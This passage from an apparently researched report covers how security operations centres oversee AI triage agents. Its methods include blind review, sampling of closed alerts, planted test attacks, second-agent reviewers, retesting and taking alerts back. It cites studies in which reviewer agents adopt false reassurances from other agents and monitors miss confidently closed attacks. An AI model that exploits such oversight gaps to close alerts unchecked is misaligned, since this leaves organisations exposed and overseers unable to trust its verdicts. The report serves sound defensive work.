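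One SOC manager feared that people who were used to a tool working well in daily life would start using it for security work and find that it worked there too. At some point they would "skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They would keep skipping it until the model was making decisions that nobody realized they had handed over. He did not describe an actual incident, and the interviews recorded perceptions rather than error rates. But a few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output, and people have little reason to say that if it isn't true.

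This drift would be hard to see from the outside. The ticket would still carry an analyst's name, and if the agent is usually right, weeks could pass before an unchecked verdict caused trouble.

Analysts at the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied at first hardly used the Companion, the agent that gathered evidence and drafted their reports. It gave its lookup results as text, which the analysts would not rely on because the model might have invented it. One analyst repeated every query by hand. The researchers then had the software capture a screenshot of each page it consulted, such as the VirusTotal entry for an address. The language model could not produce images, so analysts could see at a glance that the lookup had happened.

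Analysts had used the Companion on only three tickets in the month before the change. In the last four weeks of the study they used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets, though the researchers had also improved the report layout by then. Analysts reused some or all of the draft text on 91% of 108 tickets but agreed with the verdict on only 67%. In 34 cases they deleted the action the Companion had recommended. They were evidently reading the evidence and reaching their own conclusions.

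Banstola and colleagues take this as some reassurance about overtrust. It is reassuring about malicious and uncertain verdicts, but going by the study's counts, analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. Those may all have been correct, but the study had no independent check that would have caught errors. High reuse shows that analysts found the drafts useful, but a draft that contains no false statements can still miss an attack.

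In both studies, analysts challenged the agent when it raised an alarm and were much more inclined to agree when it did not. The Companion's screenshots do not solve this problem, because they show what a search returned but not whether it was the right search. An agent that had searched the wrong log could attach a genuine screenshot of an empty result. A reviewer would need to see which logs the agent had searched, for what period, and which of the usual checks it had left out.

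### Ways to organise the review

Blind review, in which the analyst does not see the agent's verdict, removes the most obvious source of deference. The control group's 17% miss rate suggests how much this could help, but its 300 false alarms show the drawback of losing the agent's correct verdicts as well. Microsoft's trial could have tested blind review more directly, because one group read the sorted emails without seeing any verdicts. However, Bono reports that group's share of the productivity gain, not how many planted misses it caught.

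Hiding the verdict may not be enough if reviewers know that an AI has already looked at the case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians treating simulated patients with breathing failure. On difficult cases, the clinicians missed 31% of needed treatments without AI and 41% when an AI showed them a wrong prediction. They missed 42% when the prediction was withheld and they were told that the AI was leaving the decision to them, although unnecessary treatments fell back to the level without AI.

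The clinicians may have taken the AI's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. They could also see its predictions about other possible causes, which may have distracted them, so the result does not carry over exactly to a single verdict on an alert. It still matters for a SOC, because an analyst who opens a folder labelled "closed by agent" knows what the agent decided. To keep the review blind, the SOC has to mix closed alerts with escalated and unprocessed ones, and remove tags and closing notes that reveal the agent's verdict.

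A SOC can also ask analysts to record their own verdict before it shows them the agent's. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before accepting a recommendation. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier research, such techniques reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among participants who disliked effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often find the most effective versions frustrating. A frustrated analyst with a long queue may enter any verdict just to reach the next screen.

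Even experts who have already reached a judgment sometimes defer to an AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Their results improved overall with the AI, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct answer after seeing its wrong advice. A SOC can catch some of these reversals by recording an analyst's verdict before and after she sees the agent's. If she changes hers from malicious to benign after seeing that the agent called the alert benign, a second person can review the alert before it closes.

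Explanations are the easiest aid to add, and most agents already write them. In the studies that *AI Watchdog* reviews, explanations sometimes made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Across five experiments with 731 participants, they reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. That fits both the Companion's success with screenshots and Microsoft's trial, where every planted miss came with a plausible explanation and analysts would have had to examine the email itself to spot the error. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources. The same paper describes a more ambitious design that sets out the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. For the Singapore sign-in, the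 analyst would see the hotel VPN on one side and the unfamiliar browser on the other, and would have to weigh them herself.

The evidence for limiting how many verdicts an analyst reviews in a shift is indirect. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but the experts relied more on the AI and the resulting errors were larger. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, and very few of the cases an agent judges benign are attacks. These findings don't give a specific limit, but a manager can start from the time available. At the control group's pace of 2.4 minutes per harmless email, an analyst can review about 100 emails in four hours. An analyst asked to review 300 in that time would have to approve many verdicts without checking them properly. The manager can then use planted test cases to check whether analysts catch fewer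 attacks late in a shift, and adjust the limit.

These measures can be combined, but each takes time. A SOC with little time for review will get more from choosing the right verdicts to review than from perfecting how it reviews them.

### Where an hour of review finds most

The trial's figures suggest that when an analyst overrules one of the agent's malicious verdicts, a second analyst should check the email. In the 1,000-email example, analysts would overrule about 22 of these verdicts, and about 11 of those emails would be attacks. A second analyst could read all 22 in about an hour. The second analyst would miss some of the attacks too, but half of these emails are malicious, compared with one in 37 of the emails that the agent marked harmless.

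For the benign pile, a SOC can weigh the chance of an attack against the cost of missing it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard formula for deciding when an alert should go to a person:

escalate if the chance of an attack ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, a person should review any alert with at least about a 9% chance of being an attack. The average email in the benign pile has a 2.7% chance, so reading the whole pile would be worthwhile only if a miss cost at least 36 times as much as a false alarm. Both thresholds assume that the reviewer always recognises an attack. With analysts who see the agent's verdict and catch 54% of its misses, a miss would have to cost about 67 times as much as a false alarm to justify reading the whole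 pile. With reviewers as good as the control group, it would have to cost about 43 times as much. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their approach only in simulation, and it needs an agent whose stated probabilities are accurate.

Phishing reports are well suited to review because so many of them are real attacks. But in the SOC with 10,000 alerts a week, only 20 of them from attacks, an agent with 80% recall would wrongly close four attack alerts. That is about one in every 2,500 of its nearly 10,000 closures. No SOC of ordinary size could review every closure, and analysts who tried would almost never find a missed attack.

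Some closures are much riskier than average, however, and the agent's own records can show which ones. Tsegai and colleagues found that 18.4% of the alerts that agents closed in ALERT-BENCH after retrieving no records were attacks. That is far above the 9% threshold, though attacks were much more common in that test than in a real queue. A SOC can automatically route such closures to a person, along with any where the agent reported low confidence or a failed search. It can also route alerts on accounts and systems where a miss would do the most damage, such as administrators' accounts and the payment system. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review of high-impact decisions even for AIDA, their own design.

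An alert that the agent can't settle should reach the analyst as an open question, with the missing evidence listed, and not as a probable false positive awaiting approval, because analysts in Microsoft's trial investigated what the agent called malicious but deferred to it on what it called harmless. Most of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed also wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. Of the 40 alerts that the Companion called uncertain at the university SOC, analysts closed 26 as benign, left 12 as uncertain and judged two malicious.

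Targeted review will still miss attacks whose alerts the agent closed confidently on plausible evidence. Only a check that ignores the agent's confidence, such as reviewing a random sample of closed alerts, has a chance of finding them.

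## How to find missed attacks among the alerts the agent has closed

A random sample can turn up a mistake that the agent made with full confidence, but in an ordinary queue it rarely will. Suppose the example SOC hands its 10,000 weekly alerts to an agent that escalates 500 and closes 9,500. Of the week's 20 attack alerts, the agent escalates 18 and closes two. If an analyst reviews 300 closures chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one of those two is:

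1 − (9,200 ÷ 9,500) × (9,199 ÷ 9,499) ≈ 6%

The sample will include a missed attack in about one week out of sixteen, and the analyst still has to recognise it. At ten minutes per alert, the 300 reviews take 50 hours a week, more than a full-time job.

### What a clean sample proves

In most weeks the analyst will find no mistakes, but this only limits how high the error rate is likely to be. If 1% of closures were mistakes, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample of 300 with no mistakes therefore rules out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. For a sample of *n* closures, the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same limit applies to a controlled test without a miss.

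But 1% of 9,500 closures is 95 missed attack alerts a week. An agent that missed 95 and escalated 18 would have a recall of 16%, and the SOC couldn't use the clean sample to distinguish it from the agent in the example, whose recall is 90%. If the SOC pooled its samples, the upper limit would fall to about two missed alerts a week after 48 clean weeks. That limit would be meaningful only if the agent, the logs and the attackers' methods had stayed the same for most of a year.

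Random samples are much better at exposing common errors than rare ones. If an update made the agent wrong on 2% of its closures, the first week's sample of 300 would almost certainly include a mistake. Intezer, which sells an AI SOC product, has analysts review a random 5% of all alerts. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, reports that this keeps the margin of error below 2%. For 10,000 alerts, however, two percentage points is 200 alerts, ten times the number of attack alerts in the example.

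Reviewing a sample of alerts is a practice older than AI agents. Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe how the security service Expel borrowed acceptance sampling from manufacturing, where inspectors check part of a batch and accept or reject all of it. Expel treated each day's roughly 500 alerts as a batch and used an inspection level that assumes quality is already good, which a SOC with a new agent has no grounds to assume yet.

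Lawyers have a similar problem when software sorts documents for a court case and nobody reads the ones it discards. They check a random sample of the discards for relevant documents, a method called an elusion test. According to *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists, they adopted the test partly because estimating recall (the share of relevant documents found) from the whole collection takes a huge sample when relevant documents are rare. But ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discards can overstate recall, and advises also sampling the documents that people reviewed.

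The same applies in a SOC. If analysts recognise 80% of the 18 attack alerts that the agent escalates, they wrongly dismiss three or four, which is more than the agent wrongly closes. Analysts dismiss fewer than 500 alerts in total, so rechecking one of those is about 35 times as likely to find a missed attack as rechecking one the agent closed.

### Sampling the riskier closures

A SOC can improve its chances of finding missed attacks by sampling more heavily from alerts that the agent closed after its searches returned nothing, that involve important machines, or that come from rules that rarely fire. A rule that fires five times a week would contribute one alert to a random sample of 300 about every six weeks, so the agent could misjudge every alert from that rule for months before anyone noticed.

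Suppose 500 of the week's closures carry one of these warning signs, and one of the two missed attacks is among them. If the analyst spends 250 of the 300 reviews on this group and 50 on the other 9,000 closures, the chance that the sample includes a missed attack rises from 6% to about 50%.

To estimate the total number of misses, the SOC has to correct for the uneven sampling. The analyst reads half of the risky group, so each miss found there counts as two, while a miss found among the other 50 alerts counts as 180. The estimate is nearly useless as a count because one alert can raise it by 180, but finding such a miss would be a strong reason to read more alerts from that group.

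The weakness of this method is that it depends on what the SOC thinks looks risky. Across all five designs in ALERT-BENCH, 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts came from investigations that had retrieved no records, so a reviewer who read only those closures would not have seen the other 391. The miss rate also varies by type of attack. The agent in *SIR-Bench* missed about 3% of attacks overall, but the rate was 0.7% for password-guessing attacks and 6% for attacks involving misconfigured systems.

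The published runbook *AI Decision Review Guidelines* combines a small daily random sample of the agent's decisions with a weekly review of one theme, such as a particular type of alert. The random sample is worth keeping even though it finds little, because only it can reveal kinds of mistakes nobody thought to look for.

### Planting attacks with known answers

A SOC can overcome the rarity of real attacks by planting its own as test cases. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that assembles recorded attack traffic into a complete intrusion, adapts it to the organisation's own addresses, and injects it at a time the analysts don't know. The tool then compares the analysts' reports with the attack it injected. The idea comes from LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, whose staff inject artificial signals to check that they would notice a real one. In an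 experiment with 124 students acting as analysts, the tool distinguished a well-configured SOC from a poorly configured one and found no differences where none were expected.

The method works equally well on a triage agent. Suppose the SOC plants 50 attacks over several weeks and the agent dismisses five. Its estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 22%. If 20 alerts a week come from real attacks, the agent would miss an estimated one to four of them. That range is far more informative than the upper limit of 95 from a clean sample of 300 closures. With 200 planted attacks and 20 dismissals, the interval would narrow to about 6% to 15%.

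Making the planted cases realistic takes most of the work. If the SOC inserts only an alert, the agent will search the surrounding logs and find nothing, so the test will measure how it reacts to empty searches. It is better to simulate the attack harmlessly on a real machine or account, which leaves the usual traces. One person outside the shift should keep the list of planted cases, so that nobody shuts down a working server because of a test. The SOC should also record separately whether a rule fired, what the agent decided and what the analysts decided, or it will blame the agent for an attack that raised no alert.

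Ready-made simulation tools may not test the agent. Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* describes a feature that sends invented attack records through the live system to check whether detection rules fire. The feature labels the records as simulated and keeps the resulting detections out of cases, playbooks and triage. This separation is sensible for testing rules, but a SOC could pass every test without learning how its agent would judge the alerts.

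Planted cases can also mislead an agent that learns from past closures, as Elastic's does. If an analyst wrongly closed a planted attack, that closure would become a precedent for closing real attacks. The SOC should remove each planted case from the agent's history as soon as it has recorded the result.

### Fake bombs in airport baggage

Airports have far more experience with this method. Their software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the security officer spots it, and tells the officer the result at once. The UK has regulated the use of these planted images for cabin baggage, and QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the company has supported the programme for more than 20 years.

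The scores predict how well officers detect real objects. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared results from 1.2 million planted images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years, with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. The officers found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted images.

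The images also became less useful over time. In the first half-year, 93 images per officer gave a reasonably consistent score, but in the last half-year it took 189, because most officers were catching nearly all of them and their scores hardly differed. The officers may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

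Some planted images look artificial, for instance because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found this kind of misalignment in nearly one image in six. They estimated that without it, the airport's screeners would miss 12.8% of planted images instead of 11.7%, so the images can be useful without being perfect.

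A SOC that measures a 10% miss rate on planted attacks should assume that the rate for real attacks is higher. It should replace its planted cases regularly and occasionally hire testers to stage a full intrusion without telling the analysts. Planting attacks also means that analysts who review the agent's closed alerts see attacks more often, which should help them recognise real ones.

### Searching backwards from a confirmed incident

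The SOC can use every confirmed incident to search the closed alerts for related activity. If a user reports a stolen account, and investigators trace the thief to an IP address in Singapore, they can look for that address in every alert the agent has closed. They can also search for the affected accounts and machines, the thief's tools and any web addresses involved, going back to before the first known sign of the intrusion. When they find a wrongly closed alert, they should read the agent's reason for closing it and then look for other alerts it closed under the same rule for the same reason, which may belong to a different intrusion.

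These searches take hours rather than weeks, and they find the agent's mistakes on real attacks instead of staged ones. But the SOC has to keep the closed alerts, the agent's queries and the underlying logs long enough to search them. D3 Security's *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, a vendor's blog post, describes the alternative, in which investigators eventually trace a breach back to the first warning and find that the model had marked it benign.

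A backward search has to start from an intrusion that someone has already noticed. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports test runs in which detection tools had raised alerts on 39 attacks before a language model triaged the queue. The model removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert on 12 to 17 of the attacks. Analysts could have worked backwards from the remaining alerts on the other attacks, but they would have had nothing to start from for those 12 to 17.

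The agent's recall looks higher than it is when measured on confirmed incidents, because many of those incidents were discovered through an alert the agent escalated. Intrusions in which it closed every alert are the least likely to be counted.

### Hunting without the agent's verdicts

Threat hunters look for signs of intrusion without relying on alerts. They think of something an attacker might do and search the logs for it. For example, they might list every mail-forwarding rule that an employee's account created within an hour of signing in from a new country. If they skip accounts the agent has cleared, they will miss any attacks it wrongly dismissed there, so they should compare their findings with the agent's verdicts only after the search.

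That comparison also gives an estimate of the agent's recall. If hunters find ten attacks that raised alerts, and the agent escalated seven of them, its recall was about 70%. An estimate from ten cases is rough, and it will be too high if the attacks that are easy for hunters to find are also easy for the agent.

Hunting uses the most resources of these methods, because it takes senior analysts' time and most hunts find no intruder. It can't find activity that no log recorded, and hunters find only behaviour they think to search for. But it is the only method that can also catch attacks that raised no alert, like three of the eleven successful attacks at the NCSA.

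### Using a second agent as the reviewer

At AIDA's price, a second agent could reinvestigate all 9,500 closed alerts, instead of a sample, for about $1,000 a week. Whether it would find the two missed attacks depends on how often it repeats the first agent's mistakes.

Language models from different companies make the same errors more often than one would expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes on a language task.

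If that correlation held for alerts, it would remove much of the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose both agents miss 10% of attack alerts. If their errors were independent, the second would catch 90% of the attacks that the first had missed. The chance that both miss the same attack is the product of their miss rates plus a term for the correlation:

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.56 × 0.10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.06

The first agent misses 10% of attacks and 6% get past both agents, so the second catches only about 40% of the first one's misses. In the example, it would recover on average slightly less than one of the two alerts missed each week. That may still be worth $1,000, as long as the second agent doesn't also send people hundreds of harmless alerts.

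Choosing a model from a different supplier may not help. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as often as models from the same company, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap within a company. Both found that accurate models tend to make the same errors. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, freely downloadable models. By the same formula, a small model that missed a third of attacks would catch about 57% of the first agent's misses, more than the strong but similar model would. But if it were also wrong about a third of harmless alerts, it would send people more than 3,000 of them a week.

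The evidence that the second agent sees may matter more than which model it uses. The five designs in ALERT-BENCH shared one model, yet Tsegai and colleagues report that the five agreed on escalating only 32 of the 225 attack alerts. Much of the difference came from how each design had searched. A reviewer that receives the first agent's evidence, as AIDA's separate Judge does, loses the benefit of a separate search. Elastic's three agents also don't provide independent reviews, since each builds on the previous agent's output.

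A reviewer that reads the first agent's conclusions may adopt them. In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao gave language models code to check for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a necessary safety check was present, which lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Others falsely stated that a check was missing. These never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

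The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial showed the same asymmetry. The models could usually have caught the false reassurances. In the ordinary audits, one model disputed 28% of the false reassurances and 80% of the false alarms. When Liu and Gao told it to verify each note, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms.

The effect extends to reports written by other agents. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim into one agent's reading report on long documents, then had another agent use the report to answer questions about them. The answering agents adopted the claim 95% of the time, and 92% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without the report. Better models may not solve this, since *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that agents with access to a specialised prediction model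 adopted its output wholesale, and that stronger agents did so more completely.

Telling agents to be careful has had mixed results. Yang, Song and colleagues found that instructing agents to verify tool output reduced the problem, but the best instruction in Liu and Gao's first experiment failed when they tested it again on new code. It worked better to verify in a separate step, in which one call checked each note against the code and the model was then shown which notes were wrong. This raised one model's accuracy under false reassurances from 54% to 66%, though a second model's gain was small enough to be due to chance.

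A second agent should therefore start from the original alert, run its own searches and reach a verdict without seeing the first agent's, as a person does in blind review. It should not receive the history of past closures that the first agent used. If the two disagree, a person should decide, because another agent would face the same pressure to accept the reassuring answer.

Existing tools for reviewing an agent's or analyst's work often check procedure and writing rather than whether an attack was missed. PwC sells an agent that scores every ticket against the client's procedures and industry frameworks, where a human reviewer would read only a sample. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) describes a reviewer that rates reports by criteria drawn from guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Both can find missing steps and unclear writing, which is useful for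 training and for customers. But an agent or analyst could search the wrong log, miss the attack, and still earn a high score with a clear, complete report.

In a university thesis, Zane describes an agent that challenges another agent's verdicts before the system stores them, but only when the alert is high-severity or the verdict is low-confidence. In a trial on 60 real alerts, analysts gave the whole system a 90% satisfaction rating. The challenger doesn't check low-severity alerts that the first agent closed with confidence, which are many of the alerts a SOC most needs help checking.

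The SOC can measure what a second agent adds by running it on planted attacks that the first agent dismissed. If it catches two of five, that is weak evidence that it helps. The two agents' overall agreement rate is almost useless for this purpose because most alerts in the queue are harmless.

### When to repeat the tests

An agent that passed in March may fail in June. CrowdStrike, which sells triage agents, says that accuracy "will inevitably drift" without continuous evaluation. That is a strong claim from a company that also sells the evaluation as part of its product, but even an unchanged agent can get worse as the organisation and its attackers change. Four kinds of change call for a new test before the agent closes any more of the affected alerts:

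- **A new model.** Rerun the full set of stored cases, including those the old model got right. Vendors can update a model without the customer noticing, so the contract should require notice, and a monthly test is sensible anyway.
- **New instructions.** Rerun the full set here too, because a sentence added to stop false alarms from one rule can make the agent close alerts from another.
- **A new or altered log source.** Plant fresh attacks, since the stored cases contain the old logs. A renamed field is enough to make every search come back empty.
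- **A new detection rule.** Let people handle its alerts until the SOC has enough cases to test the agent on them.

Rerunning 200 stored cases at AIDA's price would cost about $22, so a SOC has little reason to skip it. Creating new cases costs more, but if a SOC reuses the old ones for too long, its scores will rise whether or not detection has improved, the same problem airports have.

### When to give alerts back to people

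The SOC should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results, because a manager who has already counted the savings will be tempted to explain away a bad score. The European Union sets a threshold in advance for airport officers, who must take extra training if their detection rate on planted images falls below it. The equivalent for an agent that fails is to stop it from closing a class of alerts, such as those from one rule or a group of similar rules.

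The right threshold depends on how well people would do with the same alerts. If analysts open every alert in a class and recognise 80% of the attacks, the agent has to show that its miss rate is below 20%. With 50 planted attacks, the 95% intervals give the following rule:

| Attacks dismissed, of 50 | What the interval shows | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The miss rate is below 20% | The agent keeps closing these alerts |
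| 5 to 16 | The miss rate could be above or below 20% | Plant more attacks, and have people read the riskiest closures meanwhile |
| 17 or more | The miss rate is above 20% | People take the class back |

The agent that dismissed five of 50 planted attacks narrowly misses a pass because its interval extends to 22%, even though its estimated miss rate is half the analysts'. An agent with a true miss rate of 10% would fall short of a clear pass in more than half of such tests. With 200 planted attacks, it could dismiss up to 28 and still pass, and would nearly always pass. Collecting more cases is therefore fairer than loosening the threshold.

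For an overloaded team, the right comparison for the agent is the whole team's miss rate, which was 40% in the example SOC. By that standard, the agent could dismiss up to 12 of 50 planted attacks and still be clearly better than what it replaced. Taking the alerts back from the agent would make detection worse unless the SOC also found people to read them.

Some failures should trigger a return to human review without any calculation. Microsoft's guide to acceptance sampling explains that in manufacturing, a single critical defect can be enough to reject a whole batch. A SOC could apply the same rule if the agent closes an alert about a real attack on the payment system or an administrator's account when evidence of the attack was available. If a log source stops sending records, the agent should stop closing alerts that depend on it until the records resume.

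Taking a class of alerts back from the agent means turning off automatic closing for that class and rechecking the alerts closed since the agent last passed a test. It also requires enough analysts to read the alerts. The example SOC's analysts used to read 2,000 alerts a week and now read the 500 that the agent escalates, so they could take back about 1,500 a week before reaching their original workload. If the SOC has cut its staff to match the smaller queue, it won't have analysts to read the returned alerts.

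## How new analysts learn when the routine cases are gone

Every check on a triage agent depends on people who can tell an attack from a backup job. They have to judge the blind samples, design the planted attacks, and take alerts back when the agent fails a test. Most of today's reviewers learned to tell the difference by closing thousands of harmless alerts, work that SOCs are now giving to agents. Arctic Wolf, a security company that organizations hire, says its AI agents resolve 60% of customers' investigations alone and people handle only 2% without AI (*AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs*, Information Age, 2026).

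### What repetition teaches

A junior analyst who sees the same phishing lure dozens of times learns what normal looks like, which helps her notice when something isn't. Zorz (2026), in *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*, calls this learning the job "the slow way". What counts as normal differs between organisations. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. An analyst who had closed that alert ten nights in a row would recognise the backups, and might notice if the data went to a new address on the eleventh night.

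Repetition also teaches analysts where to look. They learn which system records a new mail-forwarding rule, how each tool formats machine names, and how far back the logs go. A reviewer who has never searched those logs by hand will struggle to notice that an agent searched the wrong one.

Analysts sometimes sense that something is wrong with a case before they can say why, and that sense is harder to describe. The analysts Moosmann and colleagues studied often reached the right verdict without being able to name the cause. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud calls a SOC's undocumented practices "tribal knowledge" and has seen many models recommend actions that make no sense for the network in question. Instinct can also mislead an analyst. Someone who has closed 200 alerts from one rule may feel sure about the next one without reading it.

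In the example SOC, eight analysts used to read 2,000 alerts a week, or 250 each, of which about two were attack alerts. If all eight stay and share the 500 alerts that the agent escalates, each reads about 62 a week, still including about two attack alerts. Over a 48-week year, a new analyst reads 3,000 alerts instead of 12,000 but sees about as many attacks. She gets less practice with harmless activity, and the harmless alerts she still sees are the ones unusual enough for the agent to escalate, so they give her a distorted picture of an ordinary day.

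Much of that lost practice taught analysts little. They learn less from the four-hundredth hotel VPN alert than from the fourth. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the vendor Abnormal AI in which 73% of analysts said that manual or reactive tasks were stalling their careers. Analysts who wrongly close an attack alert in the live queue also usually never find out, so repetition can reinforce a mistake as easily as correct it. A SOC can therefore preserve the learning without keeping all 12,000 alerts for its analysts.

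### Whether the way in is narrowing

*SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026) describes a survey of 500 security staff and leaders in the US and UK, conducted in August and September 2026 by Swimlane, which sells automation for SOCs. All respondents worked at organisations already using AI. Muncaster reports that 47% expected AI to make entry to the profession harder, with 37% foreseeing higher requirements for junior posts and 10% foreseeing fewer chances for juniors to gain experience. Another 41% expected new specialised roles in overseeing AI. The respondents already had jobs, and their expectations don't measure how many junior posts exist.

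In the survey, 24% of respondents said AI had limited their ability to build skills. Zorz reports that 91% of this group were more satisfied with their work, compared with 92% of those who said AI had helped them learn. A manager who asks staff only whether they like the new arrangement will therefore not find out which of them are learning less.

About 92% of respondents to Swimlane's survey were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but Swimlane did not test them. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts accepted 46% of the wrong "benign" verdicts planted in the trial. The Swimlane respondents' top concern about using more AI was that analysts would rely on it too heavily.

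Barracuda, another security vendor, surveyed 2,000 mid- to senior-level IT and security decision-makers in 16 countries, at organisations with 100 to 2,000 employees. Worldwide, 56% reported workforce reductions linked to AI, evenly divided between entry-level and higher-level roles, according to *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026). If equal shares of organisations cut each kind of role, between 28% and 56% cut entry-level roles, since an organisation can cut both.

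The Australian figures are more precise. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI cuts entry-level cyber jobs in Australian firms* that, of 200 respondents, 45% said AI had replaced or eliminated entry-level roles, 33% said the same of senior roles, and 64% reported some reduction. This means about 31% cut only junior roles, 19% cut only senior ones and 14% cut both. But the survey counts an employer that cut one post the same as one that cut ten, and it covers security jobs in general, not just SOCs.

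The evidence from job advertisements is milder. *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (Cisco, 2026) uses postings in the G7 countries from the job site Indeed. Cisco wrote it for the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Google, IBM and Microsoft. From October 2025 to March 2026, cybersecurity postings with a senior title were 65.0% higher than in the same months a year earlier, while those with a junior title were 5.9% higher and all cybersecurity postings were 9.5% higher.

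The contrast is striking but concerns few jobs. Senior titles made up 6.7% of postings and junior titles 0.7%, so more than nine in ten carried neither. These shares imply that the unlabelled postings grew by about 6%, almost exactly as fast as the junior ones. Employers advertised many more posts as senior without advertising fewer as junior. Junior-titled postings had fallen by 0.6% in the previous half-year, so the trend had slightly improved. Cisco acknowledges that a title is partly a marketing choice, and an advertisement for a "SOC analyst" may still require three years' experience.

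### How much of this is due to AI

Leaders of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said AI was mostly reducing entry-level jobs, according to SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026). The institute also reports, from workforce research based on more than 900 responses, that organisations hire experienced people to meet immediate compliance and capability demands instead of developing juniors. That preference would hurt newcomers even without AI agents.

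In a 2026 survey, the vendor Fortinet attributed the lack of security skills partly to insufficient investment in people (Manufacturing Business Technology, *Report Reveals Stall in Cybersecurity Hiring*, 2026). Across technology jobs, the Linux Foundation (2026) found that organisations credited AI with creating both technical and entry-level posts. In Europe, however, AI's net effect on entry-level technical hiring was −3% (Linux Foundation, *2026 State of Tech Talent Europe Report*, 2026).

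Outsourcing is the hardest cause to separate from AI. A company that replaces its own SOC with a hired service loses its junior posts whether or not the service uses AI, and the service may employ some juniors of its own. Barracuda's headline figures rely on employers' own explanations for their cuts, and Indeed's data count job postings without recording the reasons behind them. D3 Security's *SOC Rebuild Index 2026* (2026) counts about three engineering-type roles for every SOC analyst role in 665 US postings and concludes that the market is "inverting". But the vendor collected the postings in a single month, so they can't show whether the ratio has changed.

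A convincing study would track junior jobs at similar organisations that adopted agents at different times, including jobs at their outside suppliers. Without one, the safest reading is that many employers have cut junior roles and blame AI, that advertised junior posts have grown slowly, and that AI's contribution is unknown.

### Gartner's two forecasts

The research firm Gartner predicts that basic security analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams by 2030. Its analyst Pete Shoard explains why in The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025). He expects managers to push automation to cut costs, training to shift from work on real cases towards data entry and building automated processes, and expertise to gather at vendors and outsourced providers. Each step is plausible, but Shoard offers no measurements of skill. The forecast also doesn't define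 how much skill a team must lose to count, so it will be hard to tell in 2030 whether Gartner was right.

Gartner also expects a third of senior security operations roles to stay vacant for more than a year by 2028. In Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, Shoard and Jeremy D'Hoinne argue that fewer entry-level jobs will leave fewer people with the experience to become incident responders and threat hunters. They give no data for this forecast either. The closest current measurement is from the SANS Institute, which found that 55% of senior hires already take six months or longer. Senior staff are evidently scarce, but the shortage began before today's juniors could have missed much training.

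### Evidence from doctors and programmers

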